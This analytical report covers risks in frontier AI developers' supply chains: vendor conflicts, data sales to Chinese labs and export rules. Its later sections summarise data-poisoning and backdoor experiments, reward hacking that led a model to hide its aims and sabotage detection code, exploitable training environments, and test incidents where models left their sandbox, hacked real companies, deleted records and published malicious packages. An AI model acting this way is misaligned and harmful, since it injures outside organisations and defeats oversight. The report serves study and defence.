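Anthropic had more control over Mythos Preview because it could decide which accounts had permission to use the model. The right fix depends on whether the contractor's account was supposed to have that permission. If it was, Anthropic could tie the account to an approved device, which makes a login harder to share, and look for unusual use. If it wasn't, the system should have refused the request even from someone who knew where the model was. Reports that the group had to guess the location make it somewhat more likely that the account wasn't supposed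 to have permission, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it was.

In the six days between Mercor's public confirmation and the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic could also have changed the conventions that made the location guessable. But it may not have known in April that this information had leaked, because Mercor was still investigating and reported the results only in June.

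## Data vendors owned by or selling to competitors

A developer's secrets can lawfully reach a competitor through one of the developer's vendors. The competitor might buy part of the vendor, as Meta did with Scale AI in 2025, or become a customer. Chinese developers reportedly buy from several American companies that also supply OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta invested a reported $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data vendor whose customers included Meta's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts Meta's stake at 49% and notes that many in the industry saw the deal as close to an acquisition. Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta.

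Hovde writes that vendors such as Scale work with customers during training and help build the systems that feed data to the model. Vendors can learn a great deal this way about the model and the skills its developer wants to improve. If a developer orders graded answers on contract law in March and sends back a list of remaining errors in May, the vendor also learns how far along the next model is. The public doesn't know what Scale had learned about each customer, but Scale had been an OpenAI partner since at least 2023, when the two companies began helping businesses adapt OpenAI's models.

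OpenAI stopped using Scale after Meta invested in it, citing a conflict of interest, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025). Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, also planned to leave. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) cites Reuters' explanation that rival labs worried about strategic and technical information leaking to Meta. There is no public evidence that Meta obtained a rival's data this way.

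A vendor in Scale's position can store each customer's files separately and refuse access to anyone who works for the new shareholder. Customers would have trouble checking these measures from outside, and the measures wouldn't cover what Wang already remembered, such as any kinds of data a rival had tried and abandoned.

Part ownership also changes what a leak would cost the company that benefits from it. Let G be the value to Meta of a rival's secret, and L the value of the business Scale would lose if it passed the secret on and customers found out. Meta owns 49% of Scale, so it comes out ahead if

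G > 0.49 × L

If passing a customer's secret to Meta would lose Scale $1 billion, Meta would bear $490 million of that through its 49% stake, so the secret would have to be worth more than $490 million to Meta for it to come out ahead. Scale's other owners would bear the remaining $510 million and gain nothing. This estimate leaves out lawsuits and damage to Meta's own reputation, which could easily be larger. Scale's potential loss shrinks once Meta's rivals have left, because Scale has less of their business to lose. Leaving protects a customer's future projects but does little to protect the information Scale already has.

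Scale cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal. In December 2026 it laid off dozens more people from the team that produces data for leading AI developers, according to Livemint, citing Business Insider. Scale spokesman Joe Osborne said the company was still investing in that business and was reorganizing the team to suit its customers' changing needs. Scale has survived the loss of several of its best-known customers, mostly by turning to other kinds of work for government agencies and large organizations such as the Mayo Clinic. Forbes expected its 2026 revenue to exceed $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026), a report on privacy complaints about how Scale's Outlier platform tracks its workers, puts their number at 900,000.

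Surge AI, a vendor with no outside investors, was well placed to take over the work that Scale lost. It had already passed Scale in revenue, with more than $1 billion in 2024, while charging two to five times Scale's rates. A developer that moved to Surge no longer had to worry about Meta's stake in Scale, but Surge is one of the vendors that reportedly sell to Chinese developers.

### The evidence of sales to China

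Forbes reported on August 5, 2026, that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Roko's Basilisk's *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article about the report, explains that two data-labeling entrepreneurs supplied the figure, which they based on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labeling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that nobody has given a separate amount for reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which worry critics most.

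The figures for individual vendors account for only a small part of the $500 million. AfterQuery reportedly gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, half of its revenue. Forbes put the Chinese share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%. If Mercor's sales that quarter were about $400 million, its Chinese revenue would be $8 million, or $32 million a year. The remaining $400 million or so would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller vendors, which don't publish such figures. This is possible given Surge's size, but the total is best treated as a rough estimate.

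On November 11 the newsletter ChinaTalk published its own investigation, which named nine vendors. The evidence varies a lot by vendor, and the list doesn't establish that all nine sold RL environments.

| Vendor | Reported Chinese customers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed and messages that Forbes described; a source at an unnamed Chinese lab also said it buys from Mercor |
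| Surge AI | Tencent, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Reports by Forbes and the research firm SemiAnalysis; ChinaTalk found possible signs of sales to Tencent |
| AfterQuery | Not named | Forbes' report of its Chinese revenue |
| Turing | Not named | Documents that Forbes obtained |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | Not named | ChinaTalk's investigation |

Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

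In early December, founders of rival vendors Micro1 and Scale AI publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, cites a Forbes report that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed the company had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

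Foody's figure is compatible with the earlier 2%. He had recently put Mercor's monthly sales at $250 million, 1% of which is $2.5 million, close to the $2.7 million a month implied by the second-quarter estimate. The Chinese share could have halved mainly because the rest of the company grew. His critics compete with Mercor for the same customers and would gain if developers stopped trusting it, though Scale did walk away from a deal with China's ByteDance in 2024 on national security grounds, according to Roko's Basilisk.

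Foody's denial also does not establish what Mercor sold. A vendor can help a Chinese developer catch up without giving it anything that belongs to OpenAI.

### A customer's data, a resold product and a vendor's skill

Vendors hold some material that belongs to their customers, such as answers from an unreleased model or a customer's own labeling instructions. The contracts between developers and vendors are private, but confidentiality clauses covering such material are standard in business, and a customer could sue a vendor that broke one. The reports on sales to China don't show that any vendor handed over a customer's files. Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that much of the data behind American models' progress also ends up in Chinese labs, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. That could happen without any breach of confidence if vendors sold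 their own products to both American and Chinese labs. A Chinese developer might also have obtained customers' material from the thieves who took Mercor's files, which were on offer for an alleged $1 million, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*.

Other material belongs to the vendor. In an example from ChinaTalk, a developer wants its model to make better slides, so a vendor builds a working copy of PowerPoint and pays consultants and designers to write a rubric for grading the results. If the contract lets the vendor keep the rights, it can sell the same package to another developer at almost no extra cost. Vendors call such packages "off-the-shelf" data.

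Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same RL environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they expect those environments to work. Many environments are faulty because their copy of the software has bugs or their rubric rewards the wrong behavior, and a developer can find this out only by using computing power to test them. ChinaTalk cites a study in which the model's attempts at tasks took up more than 70% of RL training time. If a developer wastes 30% of its attempts on faulty environments, buying ones that another lab has already tested could save it up to 0.7 × 0.3, or about 21%, of its RL training time. The savings matter more in China because generating these attempts needs a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack.

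However, the same environment may not suit both buyers. A model learns little from tasks it almost always fails, so a weaker Chinese model might gain little from an environment ideal for Claude.

American developers can pay to prevent resale. ChinaTalk reports that an exclusive product may cost four or five times as much as a shared one. A vendor earns more by selling exclusively at five times the price only if it expects fewer than five buyers, so the price suggests that vendors expect to sell popular products several times. They also have reason to sell quickly, because an environment loses its value once most models can do the task. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from a few months of exclusivity, which could cost less than a permanent right.

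A developer with a central team managing its data vendors can more easily require exclusivity in every important contract and notice when two vendors are selling the same thing. The Information reported that OpenAI has such a team, while Anthropic has tried many data start-ups. It also reported that individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts with these start-ups.

The vendor's skill is the hardest thing to control. A vendor that can't resell its PowerPoint clone can still build a new one for a Chinese customer and avoid the mistakes it made the first time. Surge advertises "RL environments built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work". A contract could bar those experts from working for certain rivals for a year, but a ban on using what they had learned about writing a good rubric would be almost impossible to enforce.

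### What export rules cover

United States export controls are much stricter about computing than about training data. The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) describes how the United States began controlling advanced chips in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates. Many of these companies then rented computing in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government said it would require data centers to get a license before renting large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.

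The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Hovde wrote in 2025 that much of the trade in training data was outside BIS's authority, with two possible exceptions. The first is datasets that contain technical knowledge already under export control. For example, engineers' worked answers on how to make a controlled chip component could need a license, but a rubric for grading slides almost certainly wouldn't. The second is the software that vendors sell alongside their data.

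Export restrictions can depend on the buyer as well as the content of the data. BIS keeps a list of foreign companies to which sales of even ordinary American technology can require a license. The Pentagon added Tencent to a separate list of "Chinese military companies" in 2025. Tencent disputes the designation, which doesn't by itself forbid American vendors to sell to it. Roko's Basilisk says that nothing in the current rules prevents vendors from selling to Chinese labs. Hovde's narrower claim is safer, because a sale's legality can depend on the particular dataset and buyer.

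| What the vendor passes on | Contract with the first customer | US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own data | Normally forbids it | Apply if the content or the buyer is under control |
| A product the vendor owns | Allows resale unless the customer paid for exclusivity | The same, and may also cover software tools |
| General skill | Can restrict some work for rivals, but is hard to enforce | Cover some technical know-how, but not the general skill of making training data |

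### The argument over restrictions

Consumer Action for a Strong Economy (CASE), an American advocacy group, argues that China can now buy expertise it once had to steal. In its October 2026 report, described in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), CASE calls for targeted restrictions on advanced training products, with exemptions for public research and open academic data. CASE also wants federal contractors that do sensitive AI work to disclose sales to strategically important Chinese companies. Surge, for example, has worked for the Army and the Air Force.

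Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said that a company that wants government business should not help a Chinese company on the Pentagon's list build better AI (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

The best evidence for a transfer of capability concerns particular models. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge's RL environments played a major role in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, though neither developer has confirmed this. In a test that Mercor published, it trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor had an interest in a good result, and its guide to the work doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba. The test still suggests that fewer than 2,000 well-made tasks can noticeably improve a large model at one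 kind of work.

CASE also points to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which is competitive with leading American models. Its performance doesn't show how much of Chinese models' improvement came from American data. Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* describes other causes, including researchers trained at Tsinghua University, a habit of publishing research openly, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Z.ai of distilling its models on a large scale.

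The most serious worry is that data from American vendors might teach Chinese models dangerous skills. At a 2026 machine-learning conference in Seoul, Tencent brought a list of data it wanted, including data on cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. ChinaTalk warned that training environments for hacking or biology could be misused, but its investigation did not establish that any reported sale covered those fields. ChinaTalk also cautioned that training a model to program doesn't necessarily make it good at cyberattacks.

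Others think American data vendors are less important. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that data-labeling companies are "not absolutely crucial" and that customers have sometimes cut spending on them. She notes that Appen, an Australian vendor, increasingly works for Chinese developers, so a ban on sales by American vendors would send some orders to other countries. The Information has reported that many newer data start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over competitors.

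China also has its own vendors. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, which pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task (about $14 to $70) to show a model how they work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in this work. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026), from Chinese state media, dismissed McCaul's demand and pointed out that China supplied only about 2% of one vendor's quarterly revenue.

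Spending per developer is more informative than a vendor's Chinese revenue share, which is a poor measure of what its Chinese customers gain. If the Forbes estimate is right, the six Chinese labs spend an average of about $83 million a year each with American vendors. Hovde estimated that each leading AI lab spent roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation in 2025, about twelve times as much. But if the Chinese labs mostly buy shared products, their $83 million might buy material that would cost an American lab $330 million to $415 million on exclusive terms. The Chinese labs could probably replace much of this material, but they might lose months doing so.

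Cai opposes export restrictions because he thinks they would hurt American open-source developers. He argues that only the two or three richest American labs could afford to build their own networks of experts, so the others need vendors. If six developers equally shared the cost of making a $3 million environment, each would pay $500,000. If three of them were Chinese and a new rule excluded them, the other three would have to pay $1 million each. The effect would be small for Mercor, which gets less than 1% of its revenue from China, but could be severe for AfterQuery.

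The Chinese government may also restrict the export of training data. Regulators have discussed doing so with the country's largest AI companies, Roko's Basilisk reports. Hovde also notes that Chinese developers sometimes have to use data processed in mainland China, which is one reason American vendors set up operations there.

Export rules would solve only part of an American developer's problem, because they do not apply to sales between American companies. If OpenAI paid Surge to work out how to teach a model tax law and Surge then sold the result to Google, OpenAI would lose its lead just as it would if the buyer were Tencent. To prevent the sale to Google, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract with Surge.

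## Bought training data and control over what a model learns

An exclusive contract can stop a vendor from selling the same data to a rival, but it doesn't guarantee the data's quality. Vendors' workers write answers, rate answers and build scoring programs. Mistakes in this work can give a model bad habits, and a dishonest worker could introduce one deliberately.

### How a supplier's work becomes a model's behavior

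When a developer trains a model on worked answers, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each answer more likely. If a vendor's expert writes answer y to question x, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ produces exactly that answer, training lowers

−log π_θ(y | x)

across all the examples. Nothing in this formula depends on whether y is correct. If a chemist gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, the model learns the error in the same way as the rest of her answer, along with her habit of writing long introductions.

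Ratings affect the model less directly. They train the second model that scores its answers, commonly on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B, with scores r(A) and r(B), is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If careful raters prefer A 90% of the time, the second model learns a gap of about 2.2 between the two scores. If 30% of the ratings are random clicks, A wins only 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), and the gap shrinks to about 1.3. Training still pushes the main model toward A, but more weakly. Raters who share a bias can do more harm. If they favor long answers because they look thorough, the main model learns to pad its answers, and buying more ratings from the same people won't fix this.

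In reinforcement learning (RL), a flaw in the scoring affects the model only if one of its attempts exploits the flaw. Suppose a model tries a programming task eight times. Seven attempts fail, and one finds the correct solution in a file that the vendor forgot to delete. That attempt earns the only reward, so training makes the model more likely to search for such files. The developer may even have picked this task because a pass rate of one in eight suggested a useful level of difficulty. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model with 35 billion weights, warns that selecting training data by score or pass rate can promote exploits.

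### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far on poisoning the first stage of training (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models trained on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per weight. The other 36, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on either half or twice that amount.

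The researchers tried to make a model write normally until a trigger appeared, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data.

At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, that would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack used.

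Souly and colleagues also poisoned the worked answers that models learn from at a later stage of training, which are closer to what vendors sell. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply such data, but that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

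The experiment did not show that 250 documents could plant a dangerous behavior in a finished commercial model. The poisoned models produced gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, and the researchers did not put them through realistic safety training afterward. In a separate test on a model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers planted a trigger that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger's effect. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models, or for behaviors such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant.

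### Tests of poisoning in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behavior and added the missing later training. They poisoned the data for the first stage of training in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The hidden behavior was downloading and running an attacker's program. In the most successful version, the trigger was a folder name containing "anthropic", which could easily appear in ordinary work at Anthropic.

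When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

The attack was much weaker with less poisoned data. Hu and colleagues did one run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, and the malicious command appeared on only 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. The experiments are too different to compare exactly, but it probably takes more poisoned data to produce a harmful action that survives later training than to produce gibberish.

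The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite for a different behavior. They trained models to favor one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. After later training on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. All these models are far smaller than a current Claude or GPT.

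Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would reach a model. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the developers' usual filters. The overall chance is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages. A vendor's worker has much better odds because the developer pays to train on that worker's answers, which would only have to pass the vendor's and developer's checks. Hu and colleagues assumed that the later stages of training were clean because developers usually curate that data privately, but an attacker working for a vendor would make that assumption false.

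### Anthropic's experiment on cheating in training

A model can also learn bad behavior from scoring flaws that nobody introduced on purpose. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments they had chosen from Anthropic's own training because they knew the model could exploit them. One way to cheat was to end the program before the tests could fail, which made the scoring software record a pass.

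The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims. When they asked it to help write software to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with fictional criminals.

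Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. The researchers found three remedies that worked better:

- stopping the model from cheating in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting

The last method, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehavior by 75–90% even though the model still cheated almost every time. A likely explanation is that a model given permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with being malicious. But inoculation prompting doesn't fix the environment, so the developer still gets a model that is worse at programming than its scores suggest.

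The researchers deliberately chose exploitable environments and taught the model how to exploit them, so the experiment did not show that a vendor was at fault. The results show how flawed scoring can affect a model, which would matter to a developer regardless of who built the environment.

Flawed scoring doesn't always have such serious effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an experiment in which weak tests sometimes accepted wrong programs, which it treats as honest errors rather than attempts to deceive. According to Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, training with the weak tests changed performance on new tasks by only 0.20 percentage points. The danger therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model is making mistakes or looking for ways around the task.

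### Audits of training environments

Vendors sell their environments privately, and the detailed public audits from 2026 cover free environments or don't say who built them. The audits are still informative about bought environments, because the methods for building them are similar. ChinaTalk's investigation of data vendors reports that the vendors spend heavily on companies' private code, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. ChinaTalk explains that a developer can give its model the code from before a fix and test whether the model finds the solution. If the vendor forgets to remove the project's later history, the model can look up the fix there.

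Models do take this shortcut. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a report on a system for training coding agents, gives rates for several flaws before its developers added defenses:

| Flaw | How the model gets the reward | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The project's history is available | It reads the later fix | 4.6–20.5% |
| The model has internet access | It downloads the fix | 1.9% |
| The model can edit the tests | It changes them | 2.4–19.4% |
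| The scoring program installs the correct fix itself | It passes whatever it does | 2.5% |

*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during one training project. Some free environments gave away the answer, and others couldn't work as intended. For example, one collection lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

Rajan measured how often AI models could write a wrong solution that still passed a task's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on 22.4% of 49 tasks from a well-known programming benchmark, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. An environment that looks safe when a developer buys it may therefore become exploitable when a better model trains in it.

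Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts from data used to train an open coding model. About 19% gave a different result than the correct solution on a case the task described, but many of these differences were harmless. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the attempts to be wrong, and other AI reviews gave figures from 6.4% to 10.5%. One wrong solution recognized the random numbers the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table. No person checked the reviewers' judgments, so these rates are less certain.

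Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 difficult tasks from the same benchmark, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that did this. Training on such a task would either waste computing power or teach a model to avoid good solutions.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-known reports of poor work by raters concern Scale AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a 2025 Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale ran a program called Bulba Experts, in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot.

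A former manager told Inc. that Scale did no background checks and didn't verify the degrees its customers asked for. Scale once assigned 800 spammers to a single team, and some of the people it removed came back by hiding their locations. Many were paid for useless work.

Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had removed spam before sending anything to customers. The documents are good evidence of a serious problem inside Scale, but they don't show how much spam reached Google or whether it damaged a model. Landymore speculates that the spam might explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries.

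In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) adds that outsiders could edit some of the files. If the editable files included instructions for raters, an outsider could have changed what the raters rewarded, though there is no public evidence that anyone did. Other files labeled individual contractors "low quality" or "cheating", so Scale was at least trying to identify bad work.

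The harm from spam depends mostly on its share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on text in which they had corrupted a share ε. The loss of quality on clean text was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a varied with model size and stage of training. A developer can thus prevent much of this damage by removing most of the spam. That may not be enough for poisoned documents, since a filter that caught 90% of 2,500 would still leave 250.

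### Checks on incoming data

The simplest check is to read a random sample. If a share f of the items is bad, a reviewer who reads n items has a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of seeing at least one bad one. If 5% of a delivery is spam, reading 100 items gives a 99.4% chance of finding some. But if 250 poisoned items are hidden among a million, reading 1,000 gives only a 22% chance of seeing one, and a 95% chance requires reading about 12,000. The reviewer also has to recognize the poison, and Hu and colleagues' most effective documents looked like ordinary technical writing.

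A developer checking RL environments should sample different tasks as well as different attempts. In an audit of 4,352 attempts, *Occamy-1.0* found four confirmed cases of cheating, all on the same task. A reviewer who read 100 random attempts would probably have missed that task's flaw.

Paying two people to rate the same answer can expose careless raters. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers often use a measure called kappa:

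κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. When two AI models reviewed the suspicious solutions in Rajan's training data, they agreed 79% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was only 0.58. Comparing duplicate ratings also won't reveal errors that both raters share. For example, two spammers who paste in answers from the same chatbot may agree perfectly, and two honest raters may follow the same bad instructions.

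A developer can catch some of these errors by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. Suppose a rater must pick the better of two answers on ten such questions and get at least nine right. Someone guessing at random passes about 1% of the time, while a rater who is right 95% of the time passes about 91% of the time. The method works poorly for tasks without an agreed answer, such as judging a poem. Raters may also recognize the test questions and share them, and a saboteur can answer them all correctly and still poison a few other examples.

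Known answers are especially useful for testing an RL environment, which should pass a correct solution and fail an empty one. An empty solution that passes can expose a scoring program that installs the fix itself, and a correct solution that fails can expose tests that reject good work. These checks don't show whether a clever wrong solution would also pass. Repairs need the same checks, because a new test can introduce new errors. When Rajan used an AI model to write tests meant to close loopholes, 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution.

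Provenance records list who made each item, when, and with what tools. If a developer discovers that one rater was pasting in chatbot answers, it can use these records to find and remove the rest of that person's work. But the records are only as reliable as the vendor's checks on its workers. A record may credit a physician whose medical degree nobody verified, and even a verified expert can write a bad answer.

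A developer can also train a small model on a batch of data and compare it with one trained without the batch. The comparison can show whether the data lowers overall quality or teaches an obvious bad habit, and reading the highest-scoring attempts can uncover exploits. The comparison is much less likely to reveal a backdoor, because testers don't know the trigger. The IARPA program on hidden triggers found that working backward from a model to its trigger was probably the most successful detection method in its trials. But Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models accept too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be practical.

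Trial runs also miss flaws that only a more capable model can exploit. *Avalon-M1* describes checks before training but says the "real test" came during training, as the models improved. A developer therefore has to keep reading the model's attempts throughout the run, and it needs both the right and the technical access to change a vendor's environment without waiting for the vendor.

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), researchers at Tencent, warn in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that penalizing a model caught cheating during training can teach it to disguise its shortcuts. They propose leaving the reward for the exploiting attempt unchanged and repairing the environment while training continues. The model then has no incentive to hide the exploit, which stops working once the environment is repaired.

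None of these checks can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, limiting what it can access and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures can stop a malicious download even if the developer never finds the trigger or the data that created the backdoor.

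## One testing contractor for several developers: the Irregular incidents

Developers turn off some of a model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack, and they often hire outside companies to run these tests. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, also worked with Anthropic on the 2025 design for encrypting model weights.

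Irregular has four such customers but had only about 50 employees in September, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026). The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack in a safe environment and to do whatever it takes to succeed. Irregular then scores the attempt and recommends safeguards.

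The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information in a made-up company's network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open. Some models went looking for the information on the real internet and attacked organizations unrelated to the test.

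### What each developer disclosed

The table's details for Anthropic come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment it published in September. OpenAI (2026) described its own case. Meta's statement appears in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and Google's appears in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July.

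| Developer | When the tests ran | When the developer learned | When the public learned | Outside organizations entered | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April at the earliest | July 24, from its own review | July 30 | Three | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular; later also its models' behavior |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August at the earliest, from a further search | September | Number not given | The same |
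| OpenAI | Not stated | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 | One website | A misconfiguration in the testing environment |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 | One outside service | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 | Three | Improper internet access; the model had not acted against its training |

Adding up the organizations could count some twice, because Irregular had given one made-up company a name that matched a real domain, and models from several developers attacked that domain. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's dates start in January.

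Anthropic reported the most damage. In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic added in its September assessment that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the Python index PyPI. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

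Less is known about Meta's case. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* cites a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the other company's internal environment. That report relied on unnamed sources, and Meta's published statement doesn't mention any such change.

Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. ETV Bharat reported that Google had thought it didn't need to tell the public because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google did notify the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, and it says the three companies were informed.

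Two other incidents that summer are easy to confuse with these. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone beyond the limits of a test that AISI was running itself and for which it had deliberately turned on internet access. OpenAI says that its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was separate from the tests by outside companies. OpenAI's account is a better source than the news reports that linked that attack to Irregular, such as Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*.

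### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. The company usually checks that a made-up name doesn't belong to a real business or website. In this case it missed a little-known domain, a mistake it calls a "human oversight". The instructions gave the models addresses inside the simulated network, and most runs stayed there.

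Irregular also says that it runs at least thousands of simulations before a release, typically with 48 to 72 hours to finish them. It reports that models attacked real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It adds that ordinary monitoring software does not help much, because the models are supposed to hack and the software flags nearly all of their hacking as suspicious.

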